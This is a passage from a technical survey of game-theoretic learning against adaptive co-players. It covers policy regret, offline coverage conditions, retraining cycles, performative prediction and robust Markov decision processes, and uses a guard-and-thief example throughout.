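A player who wants low policy regret has to discover how the co-player would respond to policies the player hasn't tried. Some opponents make this impossible. Any learning algorithm has some action that it chooses in the first round with probability $p > 0$. An opponent who remembers the first round forever can inflict a loss of 1 in every later round if the algorithm chose that action, and none otherwise. The algorithm's expected loss is about $pT$, while any other constant action would have incurred no loss. Its policy regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, although its external regret is zero because its actions after the first round don't affect its loss.

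De Farias and Megiddo give a similar example in matching pennies. The opponent plays at random for the first $s$ rounds and compares the player's choices with a secret string of heads and tails. If they match, the opponent plays tails from then on, and the player can win every remaining round. If not, the opponent keeps playing at random. With $s=20$, the player has only one attempt to guess the string and less than one chance in a million of getting it right.

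Learning becomes possible if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the last $m$ actions. The player can then hold each action for a block of rounds longer than $m$ and judge it by the average payoff over the block. Against tit-for-tat, a block of ten defections that follows cooperation earns 14, and a block of ten cooperative moves that follows defection earns 27. Comparing blocks therefore lets the player see that cooperation is better, whereas comparing the two actions within a single round always favours defection.

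Arora and colleagues (2012) show how to run any standard learning algorithm in such blocks. If the original algorithm's external regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the block version's policy regret grows at most as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that means 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds. The player incurs extra regret at the start of each block, while the opponent is still reacting to the previous block's action.

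De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm also follows a strategy for a while before choosing again, and for longer each time it returns to that strategy. It scores each strategy only by the payoffs it earned while in use. In the long run, the algorithm does as well as the best available strategy if the opponent is "flexible", meaning that the average payoff from following any one strategy settles at a level that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Tit-for-tat is flexible when the strategies are "always cooperate" and "always defect", and the algorithm learns to cooperate with it.

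### Responses in Markov games

Games with several steps are harder, because the number of possible policies grows so quickly. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study a learner who plays $T$ episodes of a Markov game and chooses a policy $\pi^t$ for each. The opponent answers with $f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)$, which may depend on every policy so far, including the current one. Policy regret becomes

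$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V(\pi, f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)) - V(\pi^t, f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t))\right].$$

If the opponent always best-responds to the current policy, the learner's benchmark is its Stackelberg value, which is the maximin value when the game is zero-sum.

They first extend the example of the unforgiving opponent to Markov games. If the learner starts with the policy it was most likely to choose, an opponent with unlimited memory plays harshly from then on. Policy regret again grows linearly in $T$.

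Learning can remain impractical even when the opponent has no memory. In the next construction, the opponent ignores the learner but switches among $L$ policies from episode to episode, so each episode is a decision process drawn from $L$ possibilities, and the learner isn't told which. The learner's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T(SA/L)^L}$ over $T$ episodes, where $S$ is the number of states in each hidden process and $A$ is the number of actions. With $S=L=10$ and $A=4$, the factor $(SA/L)^L$ is about a million, so the learner needs on the order of a million episodes before its average regret becomes small. Since this opponent doesn't respond to the learner, the difficulty comes from its changing behaviour.

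Nguyen-Tang and Arora then assume that the response rule stays the same over time and depends only on the learner's current policy. This still allows an opponent who acts like a combination lock, rewarding the learner for one secret policy and giving nothing for any other. Each failed attempt rules out only one policy, so the learner may have to try them all. Even with five states, four steps and two actions, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, again about a million.

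Learning becomes feasible if similar policies draw similar responses. An opponent is called consistent if, whenever two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the opponent responds to both in the same way there. In the example with a million policies, the learner then has only 40 local responses to estimate, one for each combination of state, step and action. Policy regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. For opponents who remember several past policies, the learner has to change policy rarely and wait after each change for the response to settle. Regret still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but the bound gets worse if some states are rarely reached.

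Consistency rules out many opponents who plan ahead, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent has good reason to be consistent. Suppose a thief in an entrance hall chooses between two corridors. The guard behaves the same way in the hall under two policies, but later watches the left corridor under one and the right corridor under the other. A thief who best-responds turns right in the first case and left in the second. His behaviour in the hall changes although the guard's doesn't, so he isn't consistent. The definition better fits a co-player who reacts to the guard's local habits than one who has worked out a full best response.

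Their main bounds also compare the learner with the best deterministic policy, so they leave out policies like the maximin guard's, which has to randomise. They note that the method extends to other policy classes that aren't too large, so a designer could add a list of randomised policies to the comparison.

### When the learner sees only part of the game

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the positive result to learners who receive only partial signals about the state, such as a guard who can't see where the thief is. The extension relies on two main assumptions. First, any difference between two models of the world must show up in the learner's observations within a few steps. Second, the opponent's response must be smooth, meaning that at each step it may change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the learner's behaviour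 at that step, as that change would appear from what the opponent has seen.

The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit its data and picks the policy with the highest value under the most favourable of them. It plays this policy for several episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent's behaviour can settle, and then begins to collect data. It stops early if the new data contradict the model. This test is essential because an optimistic model may be wrong about the policy it led the algorithm to choose. Arora gives an example in which an algorithm with a fixed schedule for changing policy has an expected regret of at least $T/4$.

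With the test, policy regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in general, even against an opponent who has only one action and so never responds. The same approach works if the opponent's memory fades gradually. If the weight of the past shrinks by 10% per episode and the learner plans for 1,000 episodes, the learner should discard the first 76 episodes after each change of policy.

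The smoothness condition also excludes some important opponents. A best-responding thief goes north if the guard watches north 74.9% of the time and south if the guard does so 75.1% of the time. If the guard can choose any probability, no fixed multiple of the change in the guard's strategy can bound the change in the thief's response. The thief in the entrance hall violates the condition too. But some such condition is necessary. Arora cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang in which learning fails without one, even though the opponent has limited memory and a response rule that never changes. Arora also warns that the planning step is computationally hard in general, so the bounds show how much data a learner needs but don't provide a practical method for large games.

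### Whether an agent can simply keep learning

One proposal is to let the agent keep learning after deployment, so that it adjusts whenever a co-player finds a weakness. This works in repeated zero-sum games. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that if a learner's external regret grows more slowly than $T$, its opponent can't average more than the value of the game in the long run. A guard who keeps learning will eventually lose no more than about 0.75 a night, even to a thief who knows the learning algorithm. The maximin guard has that protection from the first night, but a guard who learns can do better against a thief with predictable habits.

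In other games, a co-player can choose its behaviour in response to the learning rule itself, since the rule is a policy that depends on history. Deng and colleagues call such a co-player the optimizer and prove that, under mild assumptions, it can average almost its Stackelberg value against any learner with low external regret. In the inspection game, the principal can inspect 51% of the time until the agent has learned to work, and earn 2.45 a round instead of the −2.5 of the Nash equilibrium. The agent's payoff is 5 in both cases, so influencing a learner doesn't always harm it. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) concludes more generally that an optimizer is better off facing a learner than another optimizer. However, *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) adds that with two or more learners, the optimizer may get less than its Stackelberg value.

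The optimizer can do much better than that against some learners. Many standard algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the action that would have earned the most so far. In the following game, each cell lists the learner's payoff first.

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays X | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Optimizer plays Y | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

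The optimizer wants to play Y while the learner plays C. If it commits to a fixed mixture, the learner will choose C only if the optimizer plays Y at most half the time, and the optimizer then averages no more than 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0. But suppose it plays X for 50 rounds and Y for the next 50. Action A earns the learner 5 in the first half, while B would have lost 50. After five rounds of Y, A's lead is gone and B is still far behind, so the learner moves to C and stays there. The optimizer earns 2 in each of the last 45 rounds, a total of 90.

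The learner ends with a total of 0. No single action would have earned more over the 100 rounds, so it has no external regret. Yet it would have earned 45 more by playing B whenever it played C. Swap regret measures how much more the learner could have earned by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it. Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with low swap regret holds the optimizer to its Stackelberg value in the long run, and that low external regret is enough if the learner has only two actions. How well continued learning protects the learner therefore depends on the algorithm it uses.

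*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best way to steer a learner can be computationally hard when the learner's algorithm is given. But a co-player can profit without finding the best plan. The plan above switches only once, halfway through.

An agent that learns after deployment must also be able to recover from its mistakes. It can recover from a policy that tit-for-tat punishes for one round, but not from one that an unforgiving opponent punishes permanently. A thief who has practised on the same alarm system may visit only once, before the agent has any losses to learn from. When encounters do repeat, the agent needs to keep each policy long enough to see the co-player's settled response, which conflicts with reacting quickly to an attack. The $\sqrt{T}$ bounds also assume that the response map stays the same. If the co-player is retrained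 each time the agent changes, the agent's older data may describe responses that will not recur.

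## Why coverage becomes a moving target

Old data lose value when co-players change their behaviour after each new policy. There is a general argument that anyone who learns a policy from data and then uses it among others will run into this problem:

1. A learned policy is reliable only in situations close to its training data.
2. The situations it meets depend on its co-players.
3. The co-players choose their behaviour in response to the policy.
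4. So the data the designer needs depend on the policy that the data produce.

If the argument is sound, a bigger dataset is not enough, because each new policy changes which data matter.

The guard's data on the loss from each combination of doors never go out of date, but the thief's habits can change overnight. The argument therefore applies mainly to data on habits, and to data on losses only while the log lacks some combination of doors.

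### Are the premises true?

The premise about reliability holds for policies that rest on data alone. A guard who knows the table of losses can work out the maximin policy without a logbook. Learned policies can also carry over to new situations if their designers make the right assumptions. Suppose the guard knows the value of the goods behind each door and that the loss at a door is proportional to that value. A few burglaries at one door are then enough to work out the loss at the other. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) builds this idea into its definition of coverage. Data cover a situation well if, among the value functions the learner considers, every one that makes small errors on the data also makes small errors in that situation. But if the learner considers the wrong functions, it can be badly wrong in situations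 missing from the data, and a co-player has a strong incentive to steer play into those situations.

Co-players can determine which situations a policy meets. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator who recommends actions to a group, as a navigation app does to drivers, and who learns by imitating an expert mediator. They construct a game in which the learner copies the expert perfectly in every recorded state, so the two are indistinguishable while everyone follows the recommendations. But if one agent disobeys at the start, play enters a state that is absent from the recordings, and the learner may recommend anything there. The extra incentive to disobey that this creates grows in proportion to the length of the game. Even infinitely many recordings wouldn't help, because the expert's play never reaches that state.

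Tang and colleagues offer two remedies. The learner can ask the expert for recommendations in the missing states, or it can use recordings that cover all the states. Even with full coverage, the error bound for plain imitation includes a factor of $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ gets smaller as coverage gets thinner. At $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is a hundred times larger than without this factor. Their algorithm, MALICE, removes the factor by giving more weight to rare states.

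Co-players do not always respond to the policy. A thief who can learn only from his own attempts, for example, may miss a small weakness. The argument does not apply if nobody can observe the policy or practise against it.

Even when all three premises are true, the conclusion could still be false, because a designer might collect data that prepare the policy for every possible response at once and then need no new data. Researchers have worked out how much this takes in the theory of offline learning, where the learner can't add to the data it is given.

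### What a log must cover

For a single agent, the log needs to cover only one good policy. The learner assigns each policy $\pi$ a cautious value $\underline{V}(\pi)$, which is low where data are scarce and which, with high probability, doesn't exceed the true value. It then picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest cautious value. If the log covers an optimal policy $\pi^\star$ well, then

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \underline{V}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \underline{V}(\pi^\star) \;\approx\; V(\pi^\star).$$

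Only the last step depends on coverage, and it concerns $\pi^\star$ alone. The learner can know nothing about other policies and simply avoid them.

A player can avoid unfamiliar actions of its own, but it can't stop a co-player from choosing unfamiliar ones. For this reason, covering the equilibrium is not enough in a zero-sum game, as Cui and Du (2022) prove in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* Their proof uses two games that differ in one cell of the payoff matrix. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player a low one.

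| | Column plays $b_1$ | Column plays $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row plays $a_2$ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The log contains the three shared cells equally often and never $a_2$ against $b_1$. In game 1 the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$, since the row player would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching and the column player would concede 0.5 instead of 0.25. In game 2 it is $(a_2,b_2)$, with a value of 0.75. The log covers the equilibrium of each game, but no one could tell from any amount of such data which game the players are in.

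Cui and Du measure error by adding the two players' exploitabilities. If the learner settles on $(a_1,b_1)$, the error is 0 in game 1 and 0.75 in game 2. If each player plays each action half the time, the error is 0.25 in both games, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. But if the column player were certain to play $b_2$, the row player would have a single-agent problem, and the same log would be enough, since it shows that $a_2$ earns 0.75 and $a_1$ only 0.5.

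The missing cell is a one-sided deviation, in which one player departs from the equilibrium while the other keeps to it. Cui and Du show that a log is sufficient if it covers all such deviations, a condition called one-sided or unilateral coverage. Their measure of it is

$$C^\star = \min_{(\mu^\star,\nu^\star)}\;\max_{s,a,b,\mu,\nu}\left\{\frac{d^{\mu^\star,\nu}(s,a,b)}{d^{\rho}(s,a,b)},\;\frac{d^{\mu,\nu^\star}(s,a,b)}{d^{\rho}(s,a,b)}\right\}.$$

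Here $(\mu^\star,\nu^\star)$ is an equilibrium, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are any other policies, $\rho$ is the behaviour that produced the log, and $d$ is the probability that play reaches state $s$ with actions $a$ and $b$ (at a given step, in games with several). The data needed for their bound grows in proportion to $C^\star$. In the two small games $C^\star$ is infinite, because one of the deviations never appears in the log.

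If each player has ten actions and the equilibrium uses one action per player, one-sided coverage includes 19 of the 100 combinations. In the guard's game it includes all four, because both equilibrium policies use both doors. In a game with many states, it includes every state that either player could reach by deviating. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* that if the second player can follow only one policy, the requirement becomes coverage of everything the first player could do, which is far more than a single agent needs.

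Cui and Du's negative result describes the worst case, and Zhang and colleagues show that limited data on deviations are often enough. Their algorithm gives each deviation the highest value consistent with the data and each candidate policy the lowest. The difference is an upper bound on what anyone could gain by deviating from the candidate, and the algorithm picks the candidate with the smallest bound. It therefore needs good data on the equilibrium and on the deviation that still looks most profitable, but only enough data on the other deviations to rule them out.

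In their example, each player has three actions and the equilibrium pays the row player 0.5. The row player would get 0.25 by deviating, and the column player would concede 0.75. Suppose half the log comes from the equilibrium and 0.1% from each of the four one-sided deviations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound based on one-sided coverage requires ten million observations for an accuracy of 0.01. But a few thousand are enough to show that all four deviations are mistakes. After that, only the equilibrium payoff has to be estimated precisely, which takes about 20,000 observations. This doesn't help the learner in Cui and Du's pair of games, where the missing cell might pay as much as 1, so the bound for $(a_1,b_1)$ stays at 0.75. The learner can still tell from the bound that its log is inadequate.

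Without such a bound, a learner can't check for one-sided coverage, because the definition refers to the equilibrium the learner is trying to find. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) avoids this circularity by starting from a reference policy that the learner knows. The log has to cover one-sided deviations from the reference, and every player incurs a penalty for straying from it. The learner can check this condition, but the error bound depends heavily on the penalty. It contains the factor $e^{\eta m}$, where $m$ is the number of players and $\eta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. With two players, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 raises the factor from about 7 to nearly 500 million. The penalty also reduces what a deviating player is assumed to gain, so the guarantee doesn't cover a thief who can abandon his old habits without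 penalty.

### Retraining after each response

Retraining can fail even without gaps in the log. Suppose the guard knows all four losses and retrains every week on the previous week's log, always choosing the single best door. The thief can see which door the guard watches that week. In the first week the guard watches south, the thief goes north every night, and the guard loses 3 a night. The log now shows a thief who always goes north, so the guard moves to the north door. The thief then goes south, and the guard loses 1 a night. After retraining on that week's log, the guard returns to the south door, and the cycle repeats, with an average loss of 2 a night.

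A longer memory helps the guard only a little. If the guard retrains on all past weeks, it watches south whenever the thief has gone north in less than 25% of them, and the thief then goes north, which raises the share. When the share is above 25%, the guard watches north and the thief goes south, which lowers it. The share settles near 25%, so the guard loses 3 in about one week out of four and 1 in the others.

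| Guard's method | Average loss per night |
|---|---|
| Best door for last week's log | 2 |
| Best door for all past logs | about 1.5 |
| Always north, with no retraining | 1 |
| North with probability 3/4 each night, with no retraining | 0.75 |

The guard with the full record ends up watching north in about three weeks out of four, the same proportion as the maximin guard, but loses twice as much because the thief can see each week's door before he acts. The maximin guard makes a new random choice every night, which the thief can't see. The learning guard of the previous section, who eventually loses no more than about 0.75, also has to randomise.

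The thief's speed matters too. If he responds to the door that the guard watched last week, the guard's information is out of date one week and the thief's the next. The weekly losses are then 3, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 1. Retraining works worst against a co-player who adapts faster than the retraining schedule.

### When retraining settles

The cycle isn't inevitable. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data,

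$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right],$$

which has the same form as $V(\pi,R(\pi))$. Retraining instead finds the best model for the data that the previous one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can reach a stable point, though people often regard it as "chasing a moving target".

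Their condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters. When the condition holds, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

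The guard meets neither requirement. The thief's abrupt switch at $p = 3/4$ again rules out any finite $\varepsilon$, and the guard's loss is linear in $p$, so it has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. With a squared-error loss, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, although always predicting one half would be best. In another of their examples, the response is smooth and can be arbitrarily weak, but the loss is linear and retraining jumps between −1 and 1.

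Suppose instead that the thief is reluctant to change his habits. He goes north 25% of the time when the guard watches north 75% of the time, and when the guard changes its share, he changes his by half as much in the opposite direction. The guard also adds a penalty of $2(p-\tfrac12)^2$ to its loss, which gives the objective some curvature. Now $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\beta=\gamma=4$, so each retraining halves the distance to the stable point. Starting from "always south", the guard watches north 87.5% of the time, then 43.75%, then 65.6%, eventually approaching 58.3%.

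How smoothly people respond depends largely on how hard it is for them to change. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, loan applicants can alter features such as the number of their open credit lines, but the simulation penalizes each change in proportion to its square. A small change in the bank's model therefore leads to a small change in the applications. The thief in the retraining cycle can change doors without any penalty. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, identifies the main difference between performative prediction and related models as the assumption of a smooth response, since the other models start from what people want. Applying performative prediction therefore requires evidence in each case that the response is smooth.

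A stable model isn't necessarily a good one either. The guard who settles at 58.3% loses about 0.81 a night to the sluggish thief, compared with 0.75 at $p=3/4$. The penalty explains part of this shortfall, but retraining also doesn't account for how the thief's behaviour would change if the guard watched north more often. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when the response is weak and the loss has enough curvature. Their guarantee doesn't cover every loss, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In another, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

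### Strategies that beat one another in a cycle

Programs that learn by playing against earlier versions of themselves can also go round in circles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$, and its result against $w$ is

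$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

In a purely transitive game, the agent that does best against one opponent does best against all of them, so it doesn't matter which opponent supplied the training data. In a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, every agent's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses against others. A program that always learns to beat its last version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting stronger.

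Cycles make it hard to tell whether the training opponents were varied enough. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that we can never rule out that an agent who looks inferior belongs to a cycle only partly included in the observed games. They recommend keeping a population of past agents and training against an equilibrium mixture of them. In two games about dividing resources among battlefields, this did much better than training against the latest version.

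It is less clear how much cycles matter in real games. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proves that Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, each player uses the early moves to signal an identity number, and a table agreed in advance then determines who plays to win and who plays to lose. These strategies are legal, but nobody trying to win would use them.

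For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. Cycles were most extensive among middling agents and shrank among the strongest and weakest, which gives the spinning-top shape in the paper's title. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in Xiangqi (Chinese chess). Czarnecki and colleagues then trained populations by repeatedly replacing the oldest agent with one that beat the current population on average. Small populations kept cycling. Populations above a critical size reached the strongest agents in almost every real game, but no population was large enough in a purely cyclic game.

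So a moderately varied set of training opponents may be enough for ordinary games between strong players. But nobody had trained the sampled agents to defeat one particular program, and an opponent built to do that may find weaknesses that no general-purpose player would.

### The equilibrium does not move

All these cycles come from aiming at the latest co-player. In a two-player zero-sum game, the designer can aim at the equilibrium instead. The rules of the game alone determine its value and the maximin policies, whatever the opponent learns or wants. The maximin guard is as safe from next year's thief as from this year's, and needs no further data. The data requirement is also fixed, because one-sided coverage depends only on the rules and the equilibrium. Cui and Du's positive result shows that a long enough log with this coverage lets the designer get as close to equilibrium as desired.

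The designer doesn't need to know the equilibrium beforehand. Retraining on all past weeks led the guard to the right proportion, and the guard would have been safe if it had randomised in that proportion every night.

The same reply applies to performative prediction. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the performatively optimal model "a moving target" that may need repeated retraining. Yet in Perdomo and colleagues' model, the data change from one deployment to the next but the response map is fixed, so the optimal model is fixed too.

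This objection shows that the argument does not hold in general. All three premises can be true of a zero-sum game even when a single dataset is permanently sufficient. Much of the target's apparent movement arises because the designer chooses to best-respond to recent behaviour. A designer who wants to exploit a co-player's old habits has to accept the risk that those habits will change.

In large games, however, designers can only approximate the equilibrium, and the errors may lie in situations that rarely come up in training. Suppose the building has a side gate that thieves tried on one training night in a thousand, and the guard's policy there loses 2 more than it should. This error adds only 0.002 to the average loss in training, which nobody would notice, but it adds 2 if a thief uses the gate every night. $C^\star$ for this log is at least 1,000, and the guard would need about 100,000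 training nights to see the gate used a hundred times. After the designer fixes the policy at the gate, the thief can look for the next weak point. The equilibrium hasn't changed, but the designer now needs better data most urgently somewhere else. A later section describes similar rounds of attack and repair in Go programs.

A zero-sum game can have several equilibria without harm, because every maximin policy guarantees the same value. The definition of $C^\star$ therefore requires coverage around only one of them, and *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) does the same for games in which players hold private information. In general-sum games, which equilibrium the log covers can matter a great deal. For example, in a log of stag hunts, both hunters might usually go for the hare, with one of them occasionally trying the stag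 alone. This log has full one-sided coverage of the hare equilibrium, and a learner will correctly conclude that neither hunter gains by deviating. But the hunters never go for the stag together, so the learner can't discover that doing so would give each of them a payoff of 4 instead of 3. *Fast Rates in $\alpha$-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) argues that one-sided coverage is ill-defined in such games, since a designer would first have to know which equilibrium to cover.

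In general-sum games, the best policy can also depend on what the co-player wants. In the inspection game, the principal did well by inspecting 51% of the time, which was just enough to make the agent work when shirking undetected paid the agent 10. If that payoff rises to 15, the agent will shirk unless the principal inspects more than two thirds of the time. The principal's own payoffs haven't changed, but at 51% it now gets −7.45 instead of 2.45. The agent worked every day in the old log, so the principal can't tell from it that the agent will now shirk. To find the new threshold, the principal has to try other inspection rates and see how the agent responds, which is the learning problem that policy regret measures.

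## Robust Markov decision processes read as games

A principal who can try out different inspection rates can learn how the agent responds. A designer who can't run such trials may instead list the ways the world might behave and plan for the worst of them. For problems with several steps, the usual tool is the robust Markov decision process. The designer knows the states, actions and rewards but knows only that the transition probabilities $P$ lie in an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, and looks for the policy that achieves

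$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

Nature is the imagined player who picks $P$.

The guard's problem fits this form if the next state records which door the thief tried. The thief's north share $q$ is then a transition probability. The loss depends on the guard's door and the next state, so the rewards are the losses in the table with their signs reversed.

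### The robust Bellman equation

For a fixed stationary policy and fixed transition probabilities, the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

Now let nature choose the probabilities out of each state separately, from a set $\mathcal{P}_s$. With the agent's policy fixed, Grand-Clément shows, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own. It has the same states, its actions in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. Lowering the value of one state never raises the value of another, so nature can minimise in every state at once. If the agent also chooses its policy state by state, the result is the robust Bellman equation:

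$$v^\star(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^\star(s')\right].$$

Each state is now a small zero-sum game whose payoffs include the values of later states. To solve the equation, one can start from any guess for $v^\star$, substitute it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$, 44 passes reduce it at least a hundredfold.

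The solution gives the best guarantee any policy can achieve, even one with memory, if the set is closed and convex and nature's choices in different states are independent. The discounted return as a whole lacks the curvature that von Neumann's theorem and its usual extensions need to apply directly. In one of his proofs, Grand-Clément therefore applies a minimax theorem inside each state, where the expression is linear in each player's choice, and joins the states with the Bellman equation. He concludes that some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, and that the agent would gain nothing by seeing nature's choice first.

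### What nature sees before it chooses

The independence condition is called rectangularity. A set $\mathcal{P}$ is state-rectangular if nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others, so that $\mathcal{P}$ is the product of the sets $\mathcal{P}_s$. It meets a stronger condition, state-action-rectangularity, if nature can also choose separately for each action within a state.

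Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with an example in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*. An agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$ in one state and has only one action in another. This gives three uncertain transition probabilities, one for each state-action pair. If each can independently take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the uncertainty set is state-action-rectangular. If the probability after $b$ must be twice the probability after $a$, the set is only state-rectangular. If the probability in the other state must also equal the probability after $a$, the set is neither.

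For the guard, the two conditions correspond to thieves with different information. Under state-action rectangularity, nature chooses one north share for nights when the guard watches north and another for nights when the guard watches south. This describes a thief who looks through the window before he picks a door. He takes 1 if the guard is at the north door and 3 if the guard is at the south, so the guard should always watch north and lose 1. Randomising doesn't help, because the guard's expected loss is then a weighted average of 1 and 3.

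The same reasoning works in any state. Nature answers each action separately, so a mixture of actions guarantees a weighted average of what each action guarantees alone. That can't be more than the best of them, and the robust Bellman equation simplifies to

$$v^\star(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P_{sa}\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}P_{sa}(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^\star(s')\right].$$

A deterministic policy is therefore enough, and the set doesn't even have to be convex.

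Under state rectangularity, nature must choose a single north share that applies whichever door the guard watches, like a thief who can't see which door is being watched. The guard does best by watching north with probability 3/4, which reduces the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.75.

Suilen and colleagues point out that authors often leave this assumption about what nature observes implicit, although it changes both the optimal policy and its value. A designer who picks a state-action-rectangular set because it is easier to compute with also assumes that the co-player sees every action before responding, and will get a predictable policy.

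Randomising can matter even more when play continues. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent tries to leave a state by one of two routes. Succeeding by the first is worth 1 in total and by the second 2, and each failed attempt halves the value of what follows. Nature chooses the probability $p$ that the first route works, and the second works with probability $1-p$. If the agent always takes the same route, nature can block it forever, so either deterministic policy guarantees only 0. An agent who takes the first route with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 73%, guarantees 0.85.

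If nature's choice in a state has $d$ degrees of freedom, some optimal policy randomizes among at most $d+1$ actions there. For example, if the possible thieves differ in only one number, a guard with ten doors to watch never needs to randomize among more than two of them.

### The equivalence with zero-sum games

To write out the game for a state-action-rectangular set, Grand-Clément adds a new state $(s,a)$ for every state-action pair. The agent moves at $s$, and choosing $a$ leads to $(s,a)$ with certainty. Nature then picks a distribution from $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, from which the next original state is drawn. Each original step becomes two moves, so the game discounts by $\sqrt\gamma$ per move and rescales the rewards to match. The result is a zero-sum Markov game in which the players take turns. For a state-rectangular set, the agent and nature move simultaneously at $s$, as in Shapley's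 original model.

Satia and Lave noted the resemblance to games in 1973, in what Grand-Clément identifies as the first paper on robust Markov decision processes. He credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with the modern state-action-rectangular model and its connection to turn-based games, and Wiesemann et al. (2013) with naming the state-rectangular model.

Garrido-Merchán calls a correspondence between two models an exact reduction if a theorem supplies a map that preserves both values and solutions, and a structural analogy if the map needs assumptions that can fail. By this standard, the game reading of a robust decision process is an exact reduction only if nature's aims are exactly opposed to the agent's, its choices in different states are independent, and the order of moves in the game matches what nature sees. In the simultaneous version, the uncertainty set must also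 be convex, because nature may randomise and its mixtures would otherwise fall outside the set.

### Putting a real co-player in nature's place

A game can also be read as a robust Markov decision process. In a two-player Markov game where both players move simultaneously, let the co-player use any policy $\nu$ that depends only on the current state. As before, averaging over its actions gives the transition probabilities that the agent faces. Because the co-player can choose $\nu(\cdot\mid s)$ independently in each state, the transition probabilities it can produce form a product of one set per state. Each of these sets is closed and convex, because it consists of all mixtures of the transition probabilities that the co-player's individual actions would produce. The whole set is state-rectangular, and the robust Bellman equation applies. It is usually not state-action-rectangular, because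 the same $\nu(\cdot\mid s)$ applies to all of the agent's actions. If rewards depend on the co-player's action, the next state can record that action, as it does for the guard. Including time in the state also covers policies that depend on time.

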